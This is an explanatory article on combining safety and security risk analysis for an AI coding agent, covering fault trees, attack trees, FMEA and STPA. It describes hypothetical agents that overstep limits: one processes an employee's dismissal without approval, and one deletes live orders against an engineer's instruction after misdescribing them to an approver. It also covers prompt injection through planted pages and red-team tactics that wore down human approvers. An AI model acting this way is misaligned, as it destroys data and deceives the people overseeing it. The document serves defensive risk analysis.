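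Both kinds of tree depend on the analyst having thought of everything. Nishihara, Souma and colleagues (2022), in *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects*, warn that an attack tree doesn't itself establish that its breakdown of an attack is valid. Schneier's remedy is to give the tree to someone else, let them add what is missing, and repeat this for months if necessary. Omissions are arguably worse in an attack tree, because leaving out the cheapest route makes the cost at the top wrong, while leaving a rare failure out of a fault tree makes the total only slightly too low.

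### Three ways to join the trees

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of tree is to place an attack tree under a basic event of a fault tree. *Integrating cyber attacks within fault trees* (Nai Fovino, Masera and De Cian, 2009) combined the two methods to assess the control systems of critical infrastructure. Kolb and colleagues explain that an attacker who wants the system to fail will try to cause the basic events, so each of these can become the goal of an attack tree. For the coding agent, the attack tree under the event "the backup fails" could show an attacker obtaining the backup's password and then deleting the files. The safety team can keep its existing fault tree while the security team works on the attack tree.

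The drawback is that this method only models how attacks lead to failures, not the reverse. If an engineer accidentally leaves the backup's password in a file that the agent reads, the accident makes the attack possible. It therefore belongs inside the attack tree, but the method has no clear place for it there.

An extended fault tree solves this problem by allowing both accidental failures and attacks as leaves anywhere in the tree. Steiner and Liggesmeyer took this approach in 2013 with component fault trees, which divide a large tree into smaller parts. They worried that safety analyses often left out security even as maintenance interfaces opened more systems to outsiders. An analyst can put the misplaced password and the attacker's next step under the same AND gate and keep using ordinary fault tree software.

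But this software treats the attack as just another random event. Kolb and colleagues report an argument from the work on these trees that an attack is very unlikely to cause a disruption if it appears only in cut sets with several improbable, independent events. They reply that the same is true of any event. A more serious objection is that an attacker may be able to cause the other events. For example, a backup that fails by chance one time in twenty offers much less protection against someone who can delete it.

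The third method is the attack-fault tree, which adds order and time. *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017) introduced it for systems such as power plants and medical devices. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (André, Lime and colleagues, 2019) explains the extra gates. In a "sequential AND", each step starts only after the previous one has succeeded. In a "priority AND", all the steps start together but must finish in a set order. A "functional dependency" gate makes several components fail as soon as a trigger event occurs, as when a power cut disables both an alarm and the security cameras.

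If an attacker destroys the backup and then deletes the live table, the company permanently loses its orders. If the attacker deletes the table first, and the engineers restore it before the attacker reaches the backup, the company still has its orders. An ordinary AND gate would count both sequences as a permanent loss because it ignores their order. A functional dependency gate can also help by showing that stealing one administrator's password disables the database and its backup together.

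Of the fourteen methods that Kolb and colleagues reviewed, seven combine fault trees with attack trees. None of the fourteen adds a new construct for the way safety and security affect each other, or a new measure of the trade-offs between them. The standard example of such a trade-off is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. Kolb and colleagues conclude that researchers still don't understand these interactions well. They also found no large case studies. The biggest attack-fault tree in their comparison had 24 gates, so there is little evidence about how the methods would work on a whole company's systems.

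### A drone that might hit someone

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFT-GT, software that joins the trees automatically while a system is running. Its example is a drone that could crash into a person. In a simplified fault tree, the drone crashes if a rotor is damaged (probability 0.7) or if its flight path is out of control, which can result from a miscalculation (0.2) or lost messages (0.5). The high figures are only for illustration. The OR formula gives a crash probability of 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.88.

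An attacker could also make the drone lose messages by flooding it with traffic. The attacker has to identify the components that receive messages (probability 0.1) and generate the traffic (0.8), so the attack succeeds with a probability of 0.08. In the joined tree, Pekaric and colleagues replace the original 0.5 probability of lost messages with this 0.08. The probability of a crash then falls to 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.78.

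Adding an attacker appears to make the drone safer because the simplified tree now has no way for messages to get lost by accident. Pekaric and colleagues keep a poor connection as a separate cause in a more detailed version. If the 0.5 stays in the tree as an accidental cause beside the attack, the chance of lost messages is 0.54 and the chance of a crash is about 0.89, slightly higher than before. Anyone who expands a basic event into an attack tree should therefore check that its accidental causes are still there.

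SAFT-GT finds attacks on a real system by listing its running software, looking up that software's known vulnerabilities in public databases, and attaching matching attack trees to a fault tree drawn by a safety expert. On a laboratory drone system, it found 77 relevant vulnerabilities and expanded the tree from 33 nodes to 1,845. The process took about 15 minutes. Some of this growth came from a text search that can produce false matches, and Pekaric and colleagues call models of this size rather unrealistic.

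The probabilities of the attacks come from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely it is that someone will exploit a published vulnerability. SAFT-GT converts a score *s* into a constant rate on the assumption that the probability of exploitation reaches *s* after 30 days:

rate per day = −ln(1 − *s*) / 30

For a score of 0.1, the average wait for a successful attack would be about 285 days. However, Pekaric and colleagues also quote a definition in which the score covers the first 12 months after publication. Under that definition, the average wait would be about nine and a half years. The score also describes exploitation anywhere in the world, while the fault tree requires the probability that someone attacks this particular drone.

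Pekaric and colleagues recognise that such estimates are uncertain. They advise users to ignore the absolute value of the result, the average time until a crash, and to look at how it changes when the system changes. A longer time is better, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly states the opposite.

Public databases would also miss much of what threatens the coding agent. They mostly record flaws in particular versions of software, but an agent may obey a planted web page even if it has no such flaw and every library it uses is up to date. At a workshop Pekaric and colleagues held with seven researchers, one participant said that many successful attacks are never recorded and was sceptical about relying on the calculated figures.

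### The agent's tree with an attacker in it

The company can draw a small joined tree by hand. It needs one new leaf, for sessions in which the agent obeys a planted instruction to delete orders. Suppose this happens in 1 session in 10,000. The tree now looks like this, again with invented numbers:

- The company loses orders for good (AND)
  - The live login is within the agent's reach: 0.2
  - The agent tries to delete orders (OR)
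    - It makes an error of its own: 0.01
    - It obeys a planted instruction: 0.0001
  - The backup fails: 0.05

The fault tree now has two minimal cut sets, one for the accident and one for the attack. Both contain the login and the backup, so a safeguard on either would help with both the accident and the attack. The next table shows how several changes would affect the expected number of permanent losses.

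| Situation | Accidents per 10,000 sessions | Attacks per 10,000 sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Login within reach in 2% of sessions instead of 20% | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| Half as many successful injections | 1.00 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| Attacker can destroy the backup | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| Attacker can also pick sessions with the login | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 |

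Keeping the login away from most sessions cuts both accidental and attack losses by 90%. Halving successful injections reduces total losses by only about 0.5%, because attacks cause about 1% of them. On these figures, the company should restrict the login before it spends money on a filter for planted instructions.

The last two rows drop the assumption of independence. The 5% for the backup describes chance failures, but an attacker who controls the agent may tell it to destroy the backup first. If this works often enough to raise the figure to 90%, the probability of the attack branch rises eighteenfold. The probability of the branch for the agent's own errors stays the same, because an agent that has confused two databases has no reason to target the backup.

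An attacker may also be able to choose when an injection occurs. In the starting figures, successful injections are spread evenly over all sessions, so four out of five are harmless because the login is out of reach. If the attacker plants the instruction on pages that only database engineers are likely to read, the same number of injections might all occur in sessions with the login. Attacks would then cause 0.9 losses per 10,000 sessions, nearly as many as accidents. The attacker would have made the three events happen together without raising the agent's chance of obeying a planted instruction.

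The trade-off that Kolb and colleagues found hard to express also appears in this tree. Suppose the company considers letting the agent manage the backup so that it can repair its own mistakes quickly. The chance that the backup fails after an accident would fall from 5% to 2%, but an attacker could now destroy it 90% of the time. Accidents would cause 0.4 losses per 10,000 sessions and attacks 0.18, for a total of 0.58. This is well below the original 1.01, so giving the agent access looks better if the company considers only the total. But a successful attack would be eighteen times as likely to cause a loss, and the calculation assumes that this won't attract more attackers.

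### Attackers who change their route

Because attackers look for another way in when the company blocks one, a fixed attack probability can overstate what a defence achieves.

Suppose an attacker can plant instructions in a web page, which works 30% of the time, or in the description of a tool that a company's engineers install, which works 20% of the time. According to the company's records, attackers use the two routes equally often, so 25% of attempts succeed. The company then blocks all planted instructions in web pages. If half of all attempts still use web pages, the success rate drops to 10%, and the defence seems to have cut successful attacks by 60%.

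If attackers instead learn which route works best, they succeed 30% of the time at first. After the company blocks web pages, they move to tool descriptions and still succeed 20% of the time, so the same defence has cut successful attacks by only a third. A tree with a fixed share of attackers on each route can't show this shift, however carefully the analyst has measured the shares.

It would be tempting to reply that the tree can still show which of two defences is better. That is roughly how Pekaric and colleagues defend their numbers, as relative indicators for comparing designs. But suppose the company could instead spend the money on training that makes the agent half as likely to obey instructions from either source:

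| How attackers behave | No new defence | Web pages blocked | Both routes half as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly between the routes | 25% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Always choose the better route | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Try both routes, with independent chances | 44% | 20% | 23.5% |

Blocking web pages is the better choice if attackers split evenly between the routes, but training is better if they choose the route that works best. So assumptions about attackers' behaviour can change which defence ranks best, as well as how much it helps. A relative comparison is safer when a defence affects every route. For example, keeping the live login out of reach lowers the figures in all three rows by the same proportion, as long as the attacker can't choose sessions that have the login.

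The table also shows why the choice of OR gate matters. The second row uses the attack tree rule, which takes the highest probability, and the third uses the fault tree rule. An analyst who enters attack steps into standard fault tree software is using the fault tree rule, perhaps without realizing it.

### Using uncertain numbers

There is still a case for putting probabilities on attacks. Pekaric and colleagues cite Nai Fovino and colleagues, who concluded that an analyst can calculate the probability of an attack reaching its goal in exactly the same way as in a fault tree. The arithmetic works if the analyst has sensible figures for the leaves. Many attacks are also less targeted than the adaptive attack in the example. If someone plants the same instruction on thousands of pages and never checks which agents obey it, the company faces something rather like a random hazard.

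A fault tree with no attack leaf treats the chance of an attack as zero, which is surely a worse estimate than 1 in 10,000. The company has a limited budget, so it will have to compare safeguards somehow. If it refuses to estimate the risk of attack, it may fund the safeguards whose advocates tell the most alarming story.

When a number is doubtful, it helps to ask how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. Letting the agent manage the backup looked good when 1 session in 10,000 involved a successful injection, but the advantage disappears at about 3.5 in 10,000. Even without knowing the true figure, the company should probably keep the backup out of the agent's reach, because a modest rise in attacks would make the plan a mistake. Restricting the live login helps at any level of attack.

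André and colleagues do something similar with software. They leave the time and cost of each step open instead of giving each leaf a probability, and their tool works out which combinations of values allow an attack to succeed. The company could use this to find out, for example, how quickly its engineers would have to restore the orders to finish before an attacker could reach the backup.

Another option is to drop the probabilities and estimate what an attack would cost. Suppose an attacker can either plant a page for $500 and access the backup for another $4,000, or bribe an engineer who has access to both for $20,000. The cheapest attack costs $4,500. If the company moves the backup to a separate account, which raises the cost of accessing it to $50,000, the cheapest attack becomes the $20,000 bribe. Further spending on the backup would then achieve nothing against this attacker until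 the company makes bribery harder.

An advantage of using costs is that the calculation already includes attackers' choices. However, a low cost doesn't mean anyone will attack, and a high cost may not deter someone who expects a large profit or wants revenge. The cost of planting a page is also misleading if agents at a hundred companies read it, since the attacker pays only once.

The company can also estimate how likely an attempted attack is to cause a loss. If a planted page works 30% of the time, the live login is available in 20% of sessions, and the attacker can destroy the backup 90% of the time, then 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 5.4%, of attempts will end in a permanent loss. Testers can measure much of this by attacking a copy of the system, although their estimate will be too low if real attackers use better attacks. Cutting the login's availability to 2% of sessions would lower the figure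 to 0.54%.

The frequency of attempts is a separate quantity that depends on people outside the company. The earlier figure of 1 successful injection in 10,000 sessions implies an attempt about once every 3,000 sessions. If someone publishes a wording that works and attempts rise to one in 30 sessions, expected losses from attacks rise from 0.18 to 18 per 10,000 sessions, compared with one from accidents. The company's system would not have changed, so an analyst who had recorded only the combined probability would have no reason to update it.

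## Rating accidents and attacks in a failure-mode table

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction from a fault tree, which begins with one loss and works down to its causes. In a table, the analyst lists how each part of a system could fail and what would follow, then rates each row so that the company knows which to deal with first. *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to the US Department of Defense in the 1950s. The car industry has used it since the late 1960s, according to the standards body SAE International.

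### From part to priority number

VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association, divides an FMEA into seven steps. The team sets the scope, lists the system's parts, describes each part's function, and works out how each function could fail. It then rates the risks, chooses measures and gives each one a named person and a deadline, and documents the result. For software, the guide recommends examining functions and logical failures, such as inadequate error handling, instead of individual lines of code.

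A row for the coding agent could begin like this:

- Part: the tool that passes the agent's commands to a database
- Function: run each command on the database that the task concerns
- Failure mode: a destructive command reaches the live database
- Effect: customers' orders disappear from the live table
- Cause: the configuration file contains the wrong address

The failure mode is how the part fails, and the cause is why. The same event can be either, depending on the part being examined. In a row for the configuration file, the wrong address would be the failure mode and an engineer's typing mistake would be the cause. Teams link such rows into a network to trace the typing mistake through to the missing orders.

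The team then gives each row three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity describes how bad the effect is, and occurrence how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection runs backwards: a 10 means that the existing checks would almost never catch the problem. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000. Once a measure is in place, the team rates occurrence and detection again. Severity usually stays the same, because a check may prevent some deletions but doesn't make the deletion of a table less serious.

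### The trouble with multiplying ranks

A nuisance and a disaster can have the same RPN. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure mode with severity 10, occurrence 8 and detection 3 with another rated 3, 8 and 10. Both have an RPN of 240. The first can kill a customer, although inspectors catch nearly all such defects before shipment, while the second can at worst annoy someone. Older practice made an exception for failure modes with a severity of 9 or 10, which required attention whatever their RPN.

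Multiplying the ratings is also open to a mathematical objection, because they are ranks. A failure with an occurrence rating of 4 happens more often than one rated 2, but it might be a hundred times as often rather than twice. Multiplication treats the gaps between ranks as measured quantities, so a team that numbered the same categories differently could get a different order of priorities. Many dissimilar rows also get the same RPN. For example, 21 combinations of ratings give an RPN of 80, with severities ranging from 1 to 10.

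A fixed threshold, such as acting on every row above 100, makes this worse, because a team can avoid work by lowering one doubtful rating by a point. SAE International had already played down such thresholds when the German and American car industries replaced the RPN in 2019. Suppliers had been working with two sets of rating tables, one German and one American, which caused confusion, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). The American partner, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), confirms in *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* that the joint handbook uses an "action priority" instead of the RPN. SAE International (2021) then added the method to its own standard.

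The team still rates severity, occurrence and detection, but it looks up the combination in a table that returns a priority of high, medium or low, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a software vendor's help page, explains that for a "high" row the team must either recommend an improvement or document why the current controls are acceptable. This is an improvement because the team can no longer offset a deadly effect with a good inspection record simply by multiplying the ratings. But the team still has to supply an occurrence rating, and the table can't correct a bad one.

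### A threat mode beside each failure mode

Even accidental failures are hard to rate in software. VDA's guide notes that engineers lack the reliable failure probabilities for software that they have for hardware, so the occurrence rating is mostly a judgement. The guide leaves attacks to a separate method, threat analysis and risk assessment.

Schmittner and colleagues instead put accidents and attacks in one table. Their method, failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA), adds a second chain of cause and effect for security. In this chain, a vulnerability takes the place of the failure cause, and a person, the "threat agent", must exploit it. The threat agent's closest counterpart in safety is the random event that makes a part fail. Alongside the failure mode, the method adds a "threat mode", which describes how security fails. Analysts can start from six general threat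 modes: pretending to be someone else, tampering with data, making it impossible to prove who did something, disclosing information, denying service, and gaining higher privileges.

In place of occurrence, the analyst rates four factors from 1 to 3 and adds them up:

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's motivation | Takes an opportunity | Mildly interested | Main target |
| Attacker's capabilities | Low | Medium | High |
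| System's reachability | No network | Private network | Public network |
| System's "unusualness" | Restricted technology | Commercially available | Standard |

The name of the last factor is confusing, because the most ordinary systems get the highest rating. They rate highest because attackers are likely to know more about them. Schmittner and colleagues call the total, which lies between 4 and 12, the attack probability.

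The worked example applies the method to an engine test stand, where an attacker could impersonate a measuring device. A determined insider with little hacking skill scores 3 + 1, and an opportunistic hacker with moderate skill scores 1 + 2. Sending false data about the device's condition over its mobile phone connection could cause unnecessary maintenance or leave a defect unnoticed. This attack is rated "marginal" in severity, with likelihood totals of 9 for the insider and 8 for the hacker. Intercepting configuration changes on the internal connection could destroy the engine and the stand, so its severity is "catastrophic", but the totals are only 8 and 7 because that connection is harder to reach. Because severity has its own column, the analyst can see that the less likely attack deserves more concern.

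Because the factors are added, however, high ratings on some can make up for a step that the attacker can't take. A highly skilled attacker whose main target is a standard computer with no network connection gets 3 + 3 + 1 + 3, or 10. That is more than either attacker gets for the phone connection, even though the attacker may be unable to reach the computer at all.

Schmittner and colleagues admit that they haven't calibrated the total against failure probabilities. An 8 for an attack and an 8 for a worn bearing don't mean the same thing, so the shared table doesn't yet let a company rank accidents against attacks. They looked for data in an experiment by the security company Trend Micro, which set up three decoy industrial systems and recorded 39 attacks in 28 days after filtering out automated ones. But Schmittner and colleagues advise against using such results as valid numbers. The same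 difficulty arises in *STECA*, an account of another method for analysing security threats, because it is extremely hard to rate the likelihood of a threat to a new system with no history of attacks. Work on combined tables continues. For example, *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework*, by Armato, Khatun and Fischer at Bosch (2026), proposes numerical correlation factors between safety and security for car semiconductors.

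### Two rows for one deletion

The company's agent can send a destructive command to the live database through its own error or by obeying a planted instruction. The failure mode and effect are the same in both cases, and the team rates the severity of the effect at 9. All the ratings in this table are invented.

| Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own error | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
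| An injected instruction | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| An injected instruction, after someone publishes a working attack | 9 | 8 | 8 | 576 |

Detection here means the chance of catching the command before it runs. Suppose an automatic check compares the command with the engineer's request. It catches most of the agent's mix-ups, but an attacker can word the planted instruction so that the deletion looks like part of the job.

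The RPN ranks the injected instruction above the agent's own error, and that order may well be wrong. Suppose the agent's errors are a hundred times as frequent as obeyed injections, as in the company's fault tree, and the check misses 10% of the errors and 90% of the injected commands. Errors would then reach the live data about eleven times as often as injected commands. Comparing the rows by severity, then occurrence, then detection would put the agent's error first.

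When someone publishes a working attack, the RPN for the injected instruction quadruples, even though the company's system hasn't changed. As with the attack leaf in the fault tree, the rating depends partly on people outside the company, so an occurrence rating of 2 based on a quiet year reflects the attackers active that year.

The four factors in FMVEA help show whether a change in the score comes from the attacker or the system. An opportunistic stranger with moderate skill scores 1 + 2, and an agent that reads public web pages and uses a standard model scores 3 + 3, for a total of 9. If the publication gives that stranger high capabilities, the attacker's share rises by one point and the total becomes 10. That increase barely reflects the fact that an attack that used to take skill now takes a few minutes of copying. Schmittner and colleagues recognise that attack probabilities shift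 as knowledge spreads, and conclude that security measures have a much shorter lifetime than safety measures.

An analyst who must use an occurrence rating for an attack should therefore record the rating's date, the kind of attacker it assumes, and the news that would make it invalid. It also helps to rate each proposed measure twice, once for before the attack is published and once for after. A better check that lowers detection from 8 to 4 would bring the injection row down from 144 to 72. Removing the login's right to delete live tables could lower occurrence from 2 to 1, which also gives 72. Once the attack is public, the row rises to 288 with the better check but stays at 72 with the restricted login, because knowing the right wording doesn't give the agent a permission it lacks.

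The check also needs attention after release. In manufacturing, detection often means finding a defect before the product leaves the factory, but inspection before release can't cover a web page that an attacker writes afterward. VDA's guide describes a supplement to FMEA that rates how often a malfunction occurs while customers use the product and how well the system monitors and responds to it. The supplement fits the agent better, although the frequency of attacks remains just as uncertain.

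### Losses that no single row contains

Each row follows one cause to its effects. A team might rate a broken backup as low severity because customers are unaffected while the live table is intact. The team might rate the agent deleting the live table as moderate severity because there is a backup. If both happen, the company loses the orders for good, yet neither row may look urgent. A fault tree would show the pair as a cut set, a combination of failures that together cause the loss.

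Attackers widen this gap because they can cause several failures on purpose. Schmittner and colleagues warn that FMVEA could overlook multi-stage attacks, particularly when the attacker must compromise one system to reach another. They suggest combining the table with fault trees and attack trees. A team could use the table to collect failure modes and the trees to see which of them are dangerous together.

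A table organised by failed parts also has no natural place for harm that occurs without any part failing. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to delete all orders from customers who haven't bought anything for two years, forgetting that some of them still have repairs under warranty. The agent deletes exactly those orders, and that night the backup job overwrites the previous backup with a copy of the live database. The warranty records are lost even though the agent, the database and the backup all performed their functions.

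A careful team might catch this by treating the request as a part of the system that can fail, but it would have to think of the case first. According to VDA's guide, FMEA can't guarantee completeness and leaves out risks from states nobody has specified or modelled. The guide describes this limitation as especially significant for software, where complex state changes and unforeseen behaviour can arise.

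### Microsoft's list of agent failures

A team that has never run an agent may not know which failure modes to enter. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published a list for this purpose. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) contains the list, which describes 27 failure modes identified through an FMEA of current and expected agents. It includes sample scenarios but no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection, so each company has to add its own.

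Ten of the failure modes are "novel", meaning they arise only with agents. In one, an attacker adds an agent called "security_agent" to a system that already has an agent with that name, and the system passes work to the impostor. The other 17 are "existing" failures that become more serious in agents, including prompt injection and hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact.

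The list also classes 16 failures as security failures and 11 as safety failures. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) defines security failures as those that cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity. It defines safety failures as those that affect the responsible use of AI, often by harming users or society. Both definitions are based on effects, whereas Microsoft's 2019 list sorted failures by intent. An analyst who takes "security" to mean "attack" will therefore misclassify some entries.

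"Excessive agency", for example, is under security, but its sample scenario involves no attack. A manager asks an agent for advice about an employee who is performing badly. The agent, which has access to every function of the personnel system, decides that dismissal is the best solution and processes it without asking. "Loss of data provenance" is also under security, but in its scenario, classified data loses its label as one agent passes it to another, so the system shows it to a user who isn't allowed to see it.

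"Prioritization leading to user safety issues" is listed under safety. For example, a database agent whose job is to add new entries runs short of storage and deletes all existing entries to make room. One could equally call this a loss of availability. An attacker could also cause it by filling the storage with junk.

The analyst should give each failure mode separate rows for its accidental and adversarial causes, and keep Microsoft's label in another column as a description of the effect. In the next table, the accidental causes come from Microsoft's scenarios and the adversarial ones are invented.

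| Microsoft's entry | Failure mode | Accidental cause | Adversarial cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency (security) | The agent dismisses an employee without approval | It takes a request for advice as permission to act | A colleague plants an instruction in the employee's file |
| Loss of data provenance (security) | The agent shows a user classified data | A label goes missing between agents | A user who knows that labels go missing asks questions that draw the data out |
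| Prioritization (safety) | The agent deletes existing entries | Ordinary use fills the storage | Someone floods the database with junk entries |

The accidental and adversarial causes need different ratings for occurrence and detection, but both depend on the personnel agent being able to process a dismissal without approval from outside the agent. Requiring that approval would improve the ratings in both of the agent's rows.

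Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) adds seven failure modes to the list, most of which involve an adversary by definition. They include tampering with the tools and descriptions that agents load from outside, hiding instructions in images or on screens, and "session context contamination", in which an adversary supplies information early in a session that distorts the agent's later decisions. The revision draws on a year of red-team exercises against working agents. Because red teams set out to attack, their results are good evidence of what an attacker can do but little evidence of how often the same failures happen by accident.

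An analyst should be prepared to add the accidental version of session context contamination, which would have no entry under Microsoft's wording. Suppose an engineer pastes into the session an old note that describes the live database as a test copy, and an hour later the agent deletes a table because of it. The mechanism is the same as in the attack, but the engineer meant no harm.

The red team got past human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, partly by wearing people down with requests until they approved without reading. It also split harmful actions into small steps that didn't seem to need review. So if the company requires an engineer to approve every deletion, it might reasonably give the agent's own errors a detection rating of 2, but it shouldn't use the same rating for injected instructions. Microsoft recommends generating the approval message from the command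 itself, because an agent influenced by an attacker may describe the deletion of a live table as routine maintenance.

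## Finding unsafe commands before asking who caused them

A failure-mode table has no obvious place for a loss that happens while every part works, such as when an agent correctly carries out an ill-considered request. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can find such losses because the analyst examines commands as well as parts. The analyst lists the commands that could lead to harm before asking what might cause them, so most of the analysis is the same for accidents and attacks.

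### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the accident model behind STPA. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of events in which one failure causes the next. In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing enforced a limit needed for safety, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. This can happen because a part breaks or because working parts interact badly.

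*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which used sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. The sensors were known to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements left this out. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) shows the same loss as a control loop, in which the computer gave the command to disable the thrusters in mid-air because vibration in the legs had registered as a touchdown.

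In another of the handbook's examples, a security measure caused the trouble. A car rental company in Washington state had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices, working as intended, disabled them even though no thief was involved. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

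Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons, STPA found every cause the older methods found, as well as others, and took less time and money. However, they teach and promote the method, and their handbook doesn't describe the comparisons in enough detail for a reader to judge them.

### Losses, hazards and a control diagram

STPA has four steps. In the first, stakeholders name the losses they won't accept, which can include lives, money, reputation or secrets. The analyst then identifies the hazards that could lead to those losses. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard more narrowly than usual, as a state of the system that its designers never want and that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside the system. "Aircraft in flight" isn't a hazard by this definition, because an airline needs its aircraft to fly. The agent's connection to live data isn't one either if the company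 needs it.

For the coding agent, the analyst might write:

- Loss: customers' orders are gone for good
- Hazard: current orders are missing from the live database
- Constraint: the live database must keep every current order

The constraint is that the hazard must not occur. Leveson and Thomas advise against describing hazards with words such as "accidental" or "unintended" because these words are vague. Avoiding them also keeps the analyst from excluding attacks at the start of the analysis.

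In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. Suppose the company has added an approval step, so that a database administrator must approve any deletion from the live database. The agent's loop then looks like this:

| From | To | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Agent | Tasks and limits |
| Web pages and tool descriptions | Agent | Information |
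| Agent | Administrator | A proposed deletion, with the agent's description of it |
| Administrator | Database | Permission to run the command |
| Database | Agent | Results and error messages |
| Agent | Engineer | A report of what it did |

Each controller, whether a person or a program, chooses commands based on its beliefs about the thing it controls. Leveson and Thomas call these beliefs the process model and the way of choosing commands the control algorithm. The diagram already shows a problem with the approval step, because the administrator receives no information directly from the database and relies entirely on the agent to understand the deletion.

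### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The third step is to list unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation. The analyst considers four types for each command. For the agent's command to delete data, the list might include these:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent doesn't delete a customer's old records after a valid request to erase them |
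| Given when it causes harm | The agent sends a command to delete a table that holds current orders |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent deletes a table before it has finished copying the orders to a new one |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent leaves a clean-up job running after it has removed the test records, and the job starts on real ones |

Failing to erase a customer's records doesn't make orders disappear, so the analyst would have to add another hazard, such as "the company holds personal data that it must erase". Leveson and Thomas expect this kind of revision. They also say that the four types are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command belongs to one of them. An analyst can still overlook a situation in which a command would be unsafe.

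The deletion stays on the list of unsafe commands even if there is a working backup, because STPA is a worst-case analysis in which the analyst assumes that safeguards may fail. In a fault tree, by contrast, a backup that works 95% of the time cuts the probability of permanent loss by 95%.

Each entry should describe the real situation, not what the controller believes about it. The entry "the agent deletes a table of current orders when it wrongly believes they are test records" is limited to one cause and leaves out an agent that knows what it is deleting.

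### Where the attacker comes in

The analyst distinguishes accidents from attacks only in the fourth step, when writing loss scenarios. These scenarios explain why a controller would give an unsafe command, or how a safe command could be carried out incorrectly. The handbook describes a Navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front during a planned test. An antenna was in the way, so the aircraft's software instead fired a live missile that was in a better position.

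To include security, the analyst also asks whether an adversary could have caused each scenario by inserting, falsifying, blocking or intercepting a command or a piece of feedback. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes might not engage on landing because the brake computer hasn't registered touchdown. This could happen because the wheels are turning too slowly on a wet runway or because an adversary is sending false wheel speeds, but the unsafe control action is the same in both cases.

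*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced this extension as STPA-Sec. Young and Leveson wanted security analysts to focus less on threats as the immediate cause of a loss and more on the structure that let the system enter a vulnerable state. A company can name the few losses it can't accept without knowing who might attack it, but its list of possible attackers will be long and may omit the one who does. Controlling the vulnerable state also gives the company some protection against attackers it never considered, including its own employees.

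Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, shows why looking for unsafe commands first can work. A mechanical limit on the centrifuges' speed would prevent damage from spinning too fast, whether the cause was an operator's mistake or a worm. Engineers could install the limit without knowing which was more likely.

### One deletion, three scenarios

The company can now write scenarios for one unsafe control action: the agent sends a command to delete a table that holds current orders.

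In the accidental scenario, the wrong address in the configuration file leads the agent to treat the live table as a test table, and the database's replies don't show which copy the agent has reached. The agent asks the administrator to approve a clean-up of test records, and the administrator agrees.

In the adversarial scenario, the agent opens the stranger's web page and follows the planted instruction as if the engineer had written it. It tells the administrator that the reset will fix an error, and the administrator agrees to it.

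In the agent-initiated scenario, the agent has correctly identified the live database and noted the engineer's instruction to leave it alone, but it gives more weight to her request for storage space. It describes the orders as unused data, and the administrator agrees.

Leveson and Thomas list four general reasons for an unsafe command: a physical failure, an inadequate process model, an unsafe input from another controller, and an inadequate control algorithm. The wrong address gives the agent an inadequate process model, the planted page supplies an unsafe input, and the agent that ignores the limit has an inadequate control algorithm. STPA therefore covers the agent's own decision, which the 2004 fault taxonomy did not. But for an inadequate control algorithm, Leveson and Thomas advise looking for flaws in how engineers specified or implemented it, and nobody has written down the rules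 an AI model uses to weigh a limit against a goal.

The analyst can turn the unsafe control action around to get a constraint: the agent must not send a command that deletes current orders. The company can't leave this constraint to the agent, however, because the agent is the part that would break it. A better version applies to the database:

*The live database must reject any command from the agent's login that would delete current orders.*

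This prevents all three deletions regardless of what the agent believes, whose text it follows or whether it respects the engineer's limit. It only works if the agent has no other login with more rights.

Another constraint would prevent only the attack:

*The agent must not follow instructions in web pages or tool descriptions.*

Even if the company could enforce this constraint perfectly, the agent could still delete the orders because of a wrong address or an ignored limit. The constraint is worth having, since an attacker could use a planted page to give the agent many other instructions, such as to copy the orders to a stranger. But a company that started with the threat might have added only this constraint.

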